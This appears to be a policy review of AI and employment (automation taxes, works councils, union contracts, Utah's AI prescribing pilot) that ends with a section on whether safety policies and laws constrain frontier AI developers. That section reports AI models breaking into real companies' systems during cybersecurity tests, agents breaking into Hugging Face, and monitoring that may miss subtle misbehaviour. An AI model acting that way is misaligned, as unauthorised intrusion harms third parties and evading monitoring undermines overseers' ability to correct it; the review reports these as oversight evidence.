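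Suppose each firm's team costs $1 million a year and automation would save $550,000 of that. For every dollar of demand in the local market, the team earns 30 cents more than the automated service would. Workers spend half their wages locally, and other customers spend $1.5 million per firm.

If every firm keeps its team, the market is worth $2 million per firm, and each team brings in an extra $600,000, more than automation would save. If every firm automates, the market shrinks to $1.725 million per firm, and a team would bring in only $517,500 extra, so no firm wants to rebuild one. Either situation can last with the same technology.

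These figures assume fixed wages. Falling wages make teams cheaper and narrow the range of cases in which both outcomes are possible, but Banerjee and Wang find that this doesn't always eliminate that range. Firms' expectations also affect the outcome. A firm might dismiss its team because it expects other firms to do the same, and so help create the weak market it feared.

A permanent tax on automation may not be enough to get firms in such a market hiring again, because a firm that hires people while everyone else automates will lose money. Banerjee and Wang recommend adding temporary support until enough firms have rebuilt their teams. Their argument doesn't cover businesses in which automation is also the better way to serve a growing market.

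*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) models an economy with flexible prices in which people save, own capital and move between skill levels. In this model, automation lowers consumption if low-skilled workers lose many tasks, few people move into skilled work, existing equipment becomes obsolete and a small group owns the gains. It raises consumption if productivity grows more and ownership is broader. For the same amount of automation, consumption is substantially higher if AI helps people gain skills than if it makes gaining them harder.

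Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. This placement is a rough judgement based on indirect measures, and the most important assumptions about skills and obsolescence are not estimated from data. Still, it suggests that training and ownership could determine whether automation makes most people better off, even though neither can close the gap in the layoff-trap model.

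That model also treats the share of income that displaced workers recover as fixed. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) considers two reasons this share might fall as automation spreads: more people compete for the same jobs, and workers lose valuable skills. Both versions of the model lead to the same amount of automation and the same corrective tax if all firms are alike. But if some firms automate more than others, the loss of skills causes more total damage than competition for jobs does, and it leaves some displaced workers with much worse prospects than others.

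### Slowing the spread of AI

An automation tax changes how much work firms give to AI. Governments can also influence how quickly they do it. Chen, whose model of a financial crisis also starts from lost wages, represents the share of automatable tasks that firms have automated by time *t* as

*d*(*t*) = *d*_max / (1 + e^(−κ(*t* − *t*₀))).

Here *d*_max is the highest share firms will reach, *t*₀ is the date when they reach half of it, and κ is the speed of diffusion. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Chen expects adoption to lag behind what AI can do, partly because companies have to check the AI's quality and settle who is liable for mistakes. Rules on testing or liability could therefore lower κ.

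At the midpoint of Chen's assumptions, AI can eventually do 60% of tasks and firms automate 80% of those, or 48% of all tasks. If κ is 1 per year, automation takes about 4.4 years to rise from a tenth of that level to nine tenths, and firms automate an average of almost 9% of all tasks a year during that time. Halving κ doubles the time and halves the yearly rate. If new work for people equal to 6% of tasks appeared each year, it would keep up with automation at the slower rate but not at the faster one.

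A rule requiring people to do certain tasks would instead lower the final level of automation. If it reduced the share of tasks that AI can take over from 60% to 50%, firms would eventually automate 40% of all tasks instead of 48%. Lowering κ alone delays automation without changing its final level, so it helps most if displaced workers or new industries can use the extra time.

Chen also derives thresholds beyond which workers' share of income would collapse, but these aren't reliable as printed. According to the formula in the proof, the economy is stable when

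*d* × *f*′ + β*c* > ρ′,

where the first term is the strength of displacement, the second is the feedback from lower demand, and ρ′ is the response of reinstatement to better AI. Stronger displacement would therefore make the economy *more* stable. The text next to the formula says that displacement must not be too strong. Both can't be right, so the proof doesn't establish how fast AI can improve before a collapse. The simpler point about diffusion speed doesn't depend on it.

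Chen expects companies to stop creating new positions before they lay off many workers. This would be hard to notice, because lost jobs show up in statistics more readily than jobs that were never created.

### AI systems that apply for jobs

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) models hiring and dismissal separately in a simulated labour market with 300 people and 25 firms, each of which starts with eight positions. AI systems apply for the same jobs as people. People find openings slowly, while each unplaced AI system applies to five firms per period. Firms hire the cheapest applicant who is good enough and can add or remove positions. Fofanah ran each version of the market 30 times with and without AI.

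When AI costs 70% of a human wage, it raises unemployment by 4.1 percentage points and reduces the number of people in work by 12.2. Dismissals account for 7.2 of the lost jobs and reduced hiring for 5.0. Most dismissed workers find another job, but they compete with AI applicants for the same openings while they search.

Screening affects who gets hired, but Fofanah found no clear evidence that it changes how many people AI displaces. The study compared keyword screening, which wrongly rejects some qualified people, with screening that assesses the meaning of their applications. Unemployment was 0.9 points higher with keyword screening in the market without AI and 1.0 points higher in the market with AI. AI's estimated effect on unemployment differed by 0.2 points between the two screening methods, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3 to 0.7.

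Stricter screening of AI applicants made little difference to unemployment either. When firms wrongly rejected 15% of suitable AI applicants instead of none, unemployment went from 32.1% to 32.4%. The simulation has an almost unlimited supply of AI applicants, so another replaces each one a firm rejects. An employer that checks every AI system carefully may get better systems but could still fill as many positions with them.

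Making dismissals expensive has a larger effect. A firm in the simulation replaces a worker if the savings over 12 periods exceed the cost of dismissal. If AI costs 70% of the wage, the firm saves 3.6 periods' wages, so a dismissal cost of 2 periods' wages doesn't stop it but a cost of 8 does. The higher cost prevents all dismissals and reduces the number of jobs lost from 12.2 to 5.0. The remaining losses come from hiring, which rules on dismissal don't cover. The simulation doesn't show how well real labour rules would work, since employers can often find ways around them.

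How much AI raises unemployment depends most on demand for the firms' products. When lower prices attract few extra customers, AI raises unemployment by 7.2 percentage points. When they attract many, firms expand and the increase is 0.3 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. AI does about a third of the work in both cases.

The simulation also gives a reason to be careful with an automation tax. Raising AI's cost from 70% to 90% of the wage, as such a tax might do, stops all dismissals. But it increases AI's effect on unemployment from 4.1 to 7.5 points, because firms expand less and still fill many openings with AI. At 100% of the wage the effect is 9.2 points, even though firms choose the person in every direct tie on cost. Fofanah didn't test AI that costs more than a person, in which case firms would presumably fill many of those openings with people.

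Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a different conclusion from Fofanah about higher AI costs because firms in their basic model can't expand. Fofanah lets firms expand but leaves out the effect the tax is meant to correct, which is that layoffs reduce spending on firms' products. Wages in Fofanah's model are also fixed, and the simulation starts with only 200 positions for 300 people, so its percentages aren't forecasts for a real country.

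A government considering the tax would therefore need to know how much more customers would buy if prices fell. Software customers may buy a lot more, since the number of employed engineers was still growing after AI began writing most code. In an industry whose customers already buy nearly as much as they want, cheaper AI would create fewer new jobs, and the case for a tax would be stronger.

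## What labour law, unions and licensing do to automation in practice

An automation tax would change the cost of replacing people. Labour law, union contracts and licensing rules already affect whether employers automate, often by giving someone else a say in the decision. Some can prevent automation altogether, while others only require the employer to announce it.

### Six powers over automation

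| Power | Example | Number of jobs lost | Speed of loss | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Illinois has barred AI from providing therapy since August 2025 | Lower while the ban lasts | Stops | Customers, if prices stay high |
| Delay it | A German works council blocks a dismissal until a court decides | Much the same, unless people retire or move on in the meantime | Slower | The employer, which pays wages for longer |
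| Require a human | A doctor must approve each prescription | Lower, by however much work the check takes | Slower if few people can do the checks | Customers, who pay for the check |
| Make it costlier | Severance pay | Fewer dismissals, but perhaps fewer openings too | Slower for existing staff | The employer and some jobseekers |
| Bargain over its terms | A union wins retraining or guaranteed staffing | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Often people outside the agreement |
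| Demand notice | New York asks about automation on its layoff form | Almost unchanged | Later by the notice period | Still the workers, who get more time to prepare |

One institution may hold several of these powers. A German works council, which employees elect to represent them at work, has a right to be consulted about new technology. It also shares decisions on working hours and monitoring with the employer, and can veto a dismissal unless a labour court overrules it.

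### Works councils and industrial robots

Industrial robots have affected employment differently across countries. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), researchers found lower employment and wages in the US areas most exposed to robots. In Germany, manufacturing jobs disappeared, but total local employment did not fall by a similar amount. In Japan, cheaper robots increased employment because companies expanded production. These countries differ in far more than their labour law, so a comparison within one country is more informative.

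In *Organized Labor Versus Robots?*, Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) studied production workers at German workplaces that installed their first robots between 2015 and 2018. They paired these workers with similar workers at workplaces that had never used robots, matching them on wages, experience, occupation, industry and whether the workplace had a works council. They then compared the effect of robots over the next three years at workplaces with and without a works council. The sample covered 17,721 workers at 718 workplaces.

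Robots made workers about 4 percentage points more likely to stay with their employer if the workplace had a works council. Without one, robots had no such effect, and workers' chance of having any job fell by up to about 1 percentage point. For comparison, about 12% of all the workers had left their original workplace after three years.

Works councils most helped people who would have struggled to find another job. Without a council, robots reduced the employment rate of workers aged 55 and over by about 3 percentage points, whereas younger workers who lost their jobs generally found new ones. Councils also raised the pay of people in routine manual jobs by about 3.5% relative to similar workers without a council, mainly by preventing pay cuts.

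Works councils didn't reduce the number of robots per worker. Employers with a council chose a larger share of big, fenced-off robots, which tend to be more productive. They also trained a larger share of their workers than employers without one, and the gap widened from about 5 percentage points to 15 while the robots were being installed. Findeisen and colleagues suggest that an employer that has to consider displaced workers will skip robots that save little money. They present the differences in technology and training as descriptive, not causal.

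Councils also improved job security more in local labour markets where employers could easily replace workers. Where workers were scarce, employers kept their staff with or without a council. This suggests that councils would matter most during widespread job losses, although the study covered only ordinary years.

The main weakness is that workplaces with councils tend to be larger, more productive and better paid. Matching reduces this problem but may not remove it, because a well-managed company might both get on with a works council and handle new robots well. Still, the results are good evidence that worker representation can protect existing staff without keeping the technology out.

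### How jobs become easy to automate

Worker representation may also affect how exposed jobs are to automation before an employer buys any machines. *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance* (Belloc, Burdin and colleagues, 2022) used European surveys from 2010 and 2015, each covering nearly 44,000 workers. After allowing for differences in education, occupation, company size and country, people with a union, works council or similar body at work were 3.5 percentage points less likely to have a job at high risk of automation. The association was stronger for people with less education.

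Belloc and colleagues' explanation is that employers sometimes divide work into simple, repetitive tasks because these are easy to supervise. Such tasks are also easy to automate. If employees can negotiate as a group, they may offer more effort in return for more varied work, and the employer then needs to supervise them less closely. But people with interesting jobs may also be more willing to organise, so the survey can't show which came first, and Belloc and colleagues don't claim otherwise.

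The measure of risk is also out of date. It treats solving unexpected problems, learning new things and dealing with people as signs that a job is hard to automate. Generative AI can now do some of this work, so a more varied job may protect people less than it did in 2015.

Elsewhere in Europe, workplaces with employee representation used more robots and other advanced digital tools than those without, according to *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (Belloc, Burdin and Landini, 2023), which sampled over 20,000 workplaces. An earlier version, *Robots, Digitalization, and Worker Voice* (2022), also found more training in workplaces with representation and no evidence of job losses.

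### Generative AI in German workplaces

Generative AI has spread quickly in Germany despite the works councils. *Künstliche Intelligenz in deutschen Betrieben* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026) reports that the share of workplaces using it rose from 5% in 2023 to 24% in 2025. Use was especially common at large workplaces, which are also the most likely to have councils. In 2015, 89% of employees at workplaces with more than 500 staff had a council, compared with 9% at those with 5 to 50. Large companies have many other reasons to adopt AI early, so this doesn't mean councils encourage it.

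The early effects on jobs look mild. *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs?* (Pusch, Kudic and Agyepong, 2026) draws on a survey of works councils. Many council members said that AI had reduced workloads, but the number of jobs had risen slightly after two years. In a separate survey of 440 companies, described in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, more than 80% used the time AI saved to improve their products and services, and almost three quarters used it to reduce a backlog of overtime.

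Neither result shows what the councils contributed. Everyone in the first survey has a council, so it has no comparison group. Companies that adopt AI early may also have been growing anyway. Once a backlog of overtime runs out, as it eventually does, employers have to find another use for the time or pay for fewer hours.

The councils' legal powers extend to AI. Covington's *German co-determination framework for employers* (2026) advises companies to check early whether they must involve the council, since employers now use AI for recruitment, performance management and personnel decisions.

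### Contracts and dismissal cases

Some American unions have bargained over AI and automation. After a strike in 2023, the Writers Guild of America won a contract, due to run until May 2026, under which AI-written text couldn't count as a writer's work and studios couldn't require writers to use AI. The contract protected the pay and credit of writers whom studios hired, but it didn't oblige studios to hire anyone. It therefore affected who got paid for a script more than how many scripts studios commissioned.

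In February 2025, the International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, ratified a six-year contract that bars fully automated equipment and requires agreement on staffing before employers bring in other new technology. This limits job losses until the contract expires in September 2030. The union had closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days in October 2024, and employers couldn't easily move that work elsewhere. Call centre workers would find it much harder to win the same terms, because their employer could send the calls to another country.

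Dismissal law can make replacing people more expensive where there is no such contract. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, a company switched to AI and dismissed a worker who collected map data. The company said the switch was a major change in circumstances, which can justify dismissal under Chinese law. Arbitrators ruled against the company because adopting AI was its own choice. The ruling didn't stop the company from using AI for the work, but similar rulings could make other employers retrain people or offer them better settlements.

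### What notice rules miss

New York requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of mass layoffs. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a question about whether technology or automation contributed. For someone earning $60,000 a year who would otherwise have lost the job at once, the notice period provides about $15,000 in wages. The automation question doesn't directly benefit that person, but the answers could help the state decide where to offer training.

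Employers have to identify the cause of layoffs themselves, and many could honestly give one other than AI. A company that reorganises a department, buys AI and loses a customer in the same year may not know which of these led it to lay off 50 people. Employers also don't file notices for positions they never fill.

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a more basic problem: labour institutions deal with jobs, while automation often takes over tasks. In a warehouse, robots might start moving the goods while people still pick and pack them. Everyone still has a job, so there is no layoff to report, but hours or pay may fall. Liu is writing about AI-controlled robots, but office software can change jobs in the same way.

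Liu recommends that companies report where they use such systems and which tasks the systems take over. Evidence of harm would trigger a response, such as support for the affected workers. This would make notice more useful because someone would have to act on it. But it would require far more detailed records than a layoff form does, and companies may not want to reveal how they organise their work.

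### How Utah is loosening a licensing rule

Licensing laws reserve some work for qualified people, which protects both the public and the income of those who qualify. For example, normally only doctors and certain other clinicians can prescribe medicine. In 2024, Utah created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can agree to set such rules aside for individual companies, if the agency responsible for the profession consents. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* say that an agreement lasts up to 12 months, with at most two one-year extensions, and that the office can end it at any time.

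On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments in Utah. Patients scan their faces and enter their medical history, and the app chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). The requirement for a doctor's approval loosens in three stages. The last column of the table is calculated from the rules and leaves out cases that the app refers to a doctor.

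| Patients | What doctors do | Doctors' reviews per 1,000 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Two doctors approve every prescription before the pharmacy receives it | 2,000 |
| Next 400 | A doctor reviews every prescription within a week or so of its being sent | 1,000 |
| Everyone after that | A doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month | At least 100 |

In the last stage, doctors may do only a twentieth as many reviews per prescription as in the first, though a doctor's name still appears on every prescription. The rule guarantees doctors some work at first, but by the end it mostly ensures that someone is responsible for each prescription, and one doctor could be responsible for thousands.

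Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that, for the app to advance, doctors must agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions, and it must never miss a "hard stop", a case such as pregnancy that it has to refer to a doctor.

The second condition is less strict than it sounds, because only patients who shouldn't receive the medicine test it. If one in 20 of the first 500 patients were in that group, there would be 25 such cases. An app that missed a tenth of them on average would have about a 7% chance of catching all 25. That may be acceptable for acne cream, but a riskier medicine would need a much longer trial.

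### What happened when doctors objected

Utah had already let another company, Doctronic, use AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 medicines, at $4 per renewal (see Becker's Hospital Review, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*). In April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately, saying that nobody had consulted the board. At an earlier meeting, the board's chair had said he feared nothing would happen "until we have some deaths" (KUER, *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program*, 2026).

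The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and noted that the board was only advisory. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed the letter, but the state held the power to require human involvement and could also waive that requirement.

The board's objections may still have had some effect. The office later removed two medicines from Doctronic's list. It also changed the condition for reducing supervision from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 in each group of medicines. Nolla met the board before the state approved its app, and a doctor chosen by the board oversees the reviews.

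TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports results from Doctronic's first five months, which give an idea of how much work doctors might lose. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest.

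If these rates continued after doctors stopped reviewing every case and checked only a tenth of the AI's renewals, doctors would handle 280 referrals and check 72 renewals out of every 1,000 requests, or 352 cases in total. But about 65 patients would get a renewal that a doctor would have held back for more information. Some of those delays would have been unnecessary, while others might have revealed a problem.

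After about three months, when doctors were still approving everything, the state reported no serious safety incidents and said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic's agreement was due to end in October 2026 unless the office extended it.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objects that human review becomes occasional instead of continuous under such arrangements. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher, warns that a company might change its system substantially after approval without facing the same scrutiny again. Reviewers checking a sample of prescriptions could catch a harmful change, but only after some patients had received the medicine. The state's agreements leave malpractice law in place, so companies and doctors still have a financial reason to be careful.

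It isn't clear that doctors will lose jobs. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes Doctronic's programme as a response to high costs and a shortage of clinicians. The acne app costs about $5 a month and custom-mixed medicines about $50 a month, while a visit to a dermatologist typically costs $150 to $300. Some of the app's users would otherwise have gone without treatment, and dermatologists with long waiting lists can replace the patients they lose to it. But if the same approach spread to most routine care, doctors who depend on that work could lose a lot of income.

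### Can protection speed up automation?

Dismissal costs can protect workers from automation, as in Fofanah's simulation. Suppose a worker costs $60,000 a year, AI could do the job for $50,000, and the employer looks three years ahead. AI would save $30,000, which is less than a dismissal cost of $40,000, so the employer would keep the worker. Critics of job protection argue, however, that it encourages companies to automate by making people more expensive to employ.

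When that worker retires, the employer can switch to AI without dismissing anyone and save the full $30,000. If the employer thinks there is a 25% chance of having to dismiss a new recruit later, choosing AI also avoids an expected cost of $10,000. The rule that protected the retiring worker therefore discourages the employer from hiring a replacement.

The evidence that job protection speeds up automation is weak. Works councils make dismissals harder, but Findeisen and colleagues found no difference in robots per worker between workplaces with and without them. A Europe-wide survey found that workplaces with employee representation use more technology. That fits the critics' argument, but it could also be because trained, secure employees are more willing to work with new machines, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between the two explanations.

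### People who haven't been hired yet

The stronger objection is that protection favours people who already have jobs. Suppose an employer wants to automate 100 jobs and promises not to dismiss anyone. If 10% of the remaining workers leave each year and the employer replaces them with AI, about 65 of the jobs will be gone after ten years. Nobody will have been dismissed, but other people will have lost the chance to be hired into those jobs.

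When robots reduced manufacturing jobs in Germany, part of the fall similarly came from fewer young people entering the industry. Findeisen and colleagues studied only people who had worked at the same place for at least two years before the robots arrived, so their results don't show whether existing workers kept their jobs at the expense of new workers.

*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* cites payroll data showing that employment fell by 13%, relative to other workers, among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI. This could be another example. The data come from the United States, where most employees have little legal protection against dismissal, so strong protection can't be the only reason that new entrants suffer. Companies may also cut hiring before they dismiss anyone, as Chen expects.

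There is still a case for protecting older workers first. When German firms adopted robots, younger workers who lost their jobs soon found others, while many older ones did not. Shifting some job losses from 58-year-olds to 25-year-olds could therefore reduce the total harm. This depends on the younger workers finding other jobs, which is less likely if AI is reducing entry-level hiring in many occupations at once.

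## Whether company rules and AI laws constrain frontier developers

The best evidence on whether rules constrain frontier developers comes from individual cases in which a rule did or didn't change what a company did. Researchers can compare German workplaces that have works councils with ones that don't, but they can't make a similar comparison for frontier developers, because there are only a handful of them and most of the rules they work under are less than four years old.

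### Four conditions

A rule is a binding constraint only if someone has the authority to apply it over the developer's objection and enough information to notice a violation. The sanction must also leave the developer worse off than following the rule would. There should be at least one known case in which the rule changed the developer's conduct.

A rule is more likely to work when its enforcers have authority, information and a sanction. A known case of the rule constraining someone is evidence that it has worked, but a rule can also deter people without leaving any record, as a speed camera does when every driver slows down. The lack of a known case is therefore weaker evidence against a rule than the lack of authority, information or a sanction.

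### Rules that companies write for themselves

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated frameworks describing how they would manage the risks of more capable models, according to Bengio and colleagues. Most of these measures were voluntary. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. Semafor's *AI firms unprepared for existential risk, major reports argue* (2025) describes two sets of outside ratings in which Anthropic came first, with only a C+ in one and 35 out of 100 in the other.

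Early versions of Anthropic's policy contained an unusually strong promise to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change because its tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, the US government had moved slowly on safety, and one company alone might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. It also argued that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In an interview quoted by Semafor, an executive similarly said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

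Race models predict this reasoning, and it may be correct. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before ever having to pause because of it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still commits the company to a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. The policy defines these as models able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

- If Anthropic has such a model and is clearly ahead, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
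- If all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one rival is careless, when the pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest. Version 3.1 later clarified that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, but this doesn't require it to pause, and it could do so without a policy.

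The policy is weakest on who makes the decisions. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust.

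The policy's provisions on information are stronger. Most staff can read the unredacted risk reports and report violations anonymously, and Anthropic has promised to hire an outside firm about once a year to check whether the company followed its own procedures. In April 2026 the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of risk reports, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not used this power for the August report.

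In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that nothing in the new version is a real commitment and that readers should treat it as a plan. He adds that people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. His conclusion seems right about the decision to develop or release a model, but the procedural promises are firmer because outsiders can see whether a report appears on time.

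### What Anthropic's policy changed

The best evidence that the policy affected Anthropic's conduct is its filters for dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic says it developed better filters to comply with the policy, and it activated them in May 2025. In a reply reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei says that the filters block so much harmless work that biologists joke about them, and that competitors advertise their own looser restrictions. Because the filters drive away customers, they are better evidence of a constraint than a safeguard with no commercial downside would be. Still, Anthropic might have built them without the policy, to avoid being responsible for an attack.

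The same filters also provide some of the best evidence on the other side. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' conversations with the models from May 2025 until April 2026. Contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public, so the danger was probably lower than the number of chats suggests. But Anthropic had made these filters a condition of using its models, and it left a large gap in them for eleven months. Outsiders know about the gap because Anthropic disclosed it in a risk report, which the new policy requires.

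Anthropic has also changed rules that it found hard to meet. In 2024, it admitted that it had completed a set of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it activated the new safeguards, it narrowed the accompanying security standard to no longer require protection against sophisticated insiders. A developer that can extend a deadline after missing it isn't under much pressure to meet the next one, although the longer testing interval may have been sensible, since Anthropic said that the old one led to rushed testing.

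Some of the decisions that set Anthropic back most had little to do with the policy. Amodei says that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June, which probably lost it a significant part of its lead. In the meantime, selected partners used them to find and fix security flaws. The policy didn't require this delay, because hacking isn't among the four capability thresholds in version 3.0.

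OpenAI also slowed down without a rule requiring it. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that on 18 August, a month after revealing that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company said it would develop models more slowly while it overhauled its research and training systems. These decisions show that executives can put safety before speed, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

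### Low risk with weak safeguards

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models at "low", up from "very low" in February. It supports this rating with a chain of eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning they probably couldn't do serious harm without someone noticing. In another, Anthropic claims only that its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if a model had undiscovered dangerous goals that affected its behaviour everywhere.

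The evaluator METR reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

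If the risk is low because AI systems have limited capabilities, it would be low even without the safeguards, so the safeguards have had little effect on it.

Suppose a July model would pose a 0.5% risk without any safeguards and poses a 0.4% risk with them. The company can truthfully report a low risk, although its safeguards have removed only a tenth of a percentage point. Now suppose a much stronger model would pose a 10% risk without safeguards. If the safeguards still removed a fifth of the risk, 8% would remain, and if the new model could evade the monitoring, even more would. Neither the 0.4% figure nor a year without a catastrophe helps anyone predict which of these will happen.

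Institutions could deserve more credit if they were the reason capabilities were still limited, but there is little sign of this at Anthropic. METR found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What an evaluator can see and change

METR published two more documents about Anthropic on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A threshold can trigger precautions only when the person responsible decides a model has crossed it. At Anthropic, an employee makes that decision, often from ambiguous evidence.

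Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is plausible, but it would justify hiding more as the research became more dangerous. A regulator with a duty of confidentiality could see the evidence without publishing it.

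The terms of access also vary. For the October review, METR's staff worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic didn't use the veto or redact anything, and METR expects different terms in future.

METR has no power to punish, but it has affected what Anthropic knows and publishes. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

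METR's request for records led Anthropic to discover a break-in by one of its models. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff collecting material for METR noticed a set of records that this search had missed. Those records contained a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

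The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, until preparing evidence for an outsider revealed it. This is good evidence that outside access improves information, but whether that information changes anything still depends on the company.

Anthropic must also answer to investors. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* describes the registration statement the company filed in October before its planned stock market listing. In it, Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour. Companies that mislead investors can face expensive lawsuits, so they may admit some problems more reliably under securities law than under a voluntary safety policy. But securities law protects investors, and a company can comply by disclosing a danger without reducing it.

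### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to an Associated Press report in Global News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

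The researchers dispute this. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces a statement in which he says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He believes OpenAI actually fired him because he had warned for months that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies leaking intellectual property, and the researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material.

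Both accounts could be partly true. A company needs confidentiality rules, and employees who deal with inspectors have more opportunities than others to break them. Without the findings of OpenAI's investigation, outsiders can't tell whether the three broke those rules.

The effect on oversight depends more on what the remaining staff believe than on who is right. If they think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will tell the evaluator less. The three researchers wrote that they feared this. METR has no power to penalize OpenAI, which can dismiss an employee quickly.

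California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law. But the protection covers only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't cover reports to outside evaluators, so a developer might be able to discourage employees from talking to them without breaking this part of the law.

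David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned at around the same time. He argues in an essay that new rules won't be enough without a strong safety culture. Mowshowitz, who discusses the essay in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, adds that determined people can get round any rule. Their argument is a reasonable objection to relying on the four conditions alone. But outsiders would find a company's culture even harder to check than its paperwork, and they often learn about it from people who have just left.

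### What the laws require

Governments have started to turn company frameworks into legal duties. The table gives the main provisions of three laws.

| Law | Main duties | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
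| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Register with the state and publish a safety framework | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act, with duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Test the most capable models, reduce systemic risks and protect the models from theft | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

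Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), the law is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Audits could give California and New York information they would otherwise have to get from the companies.

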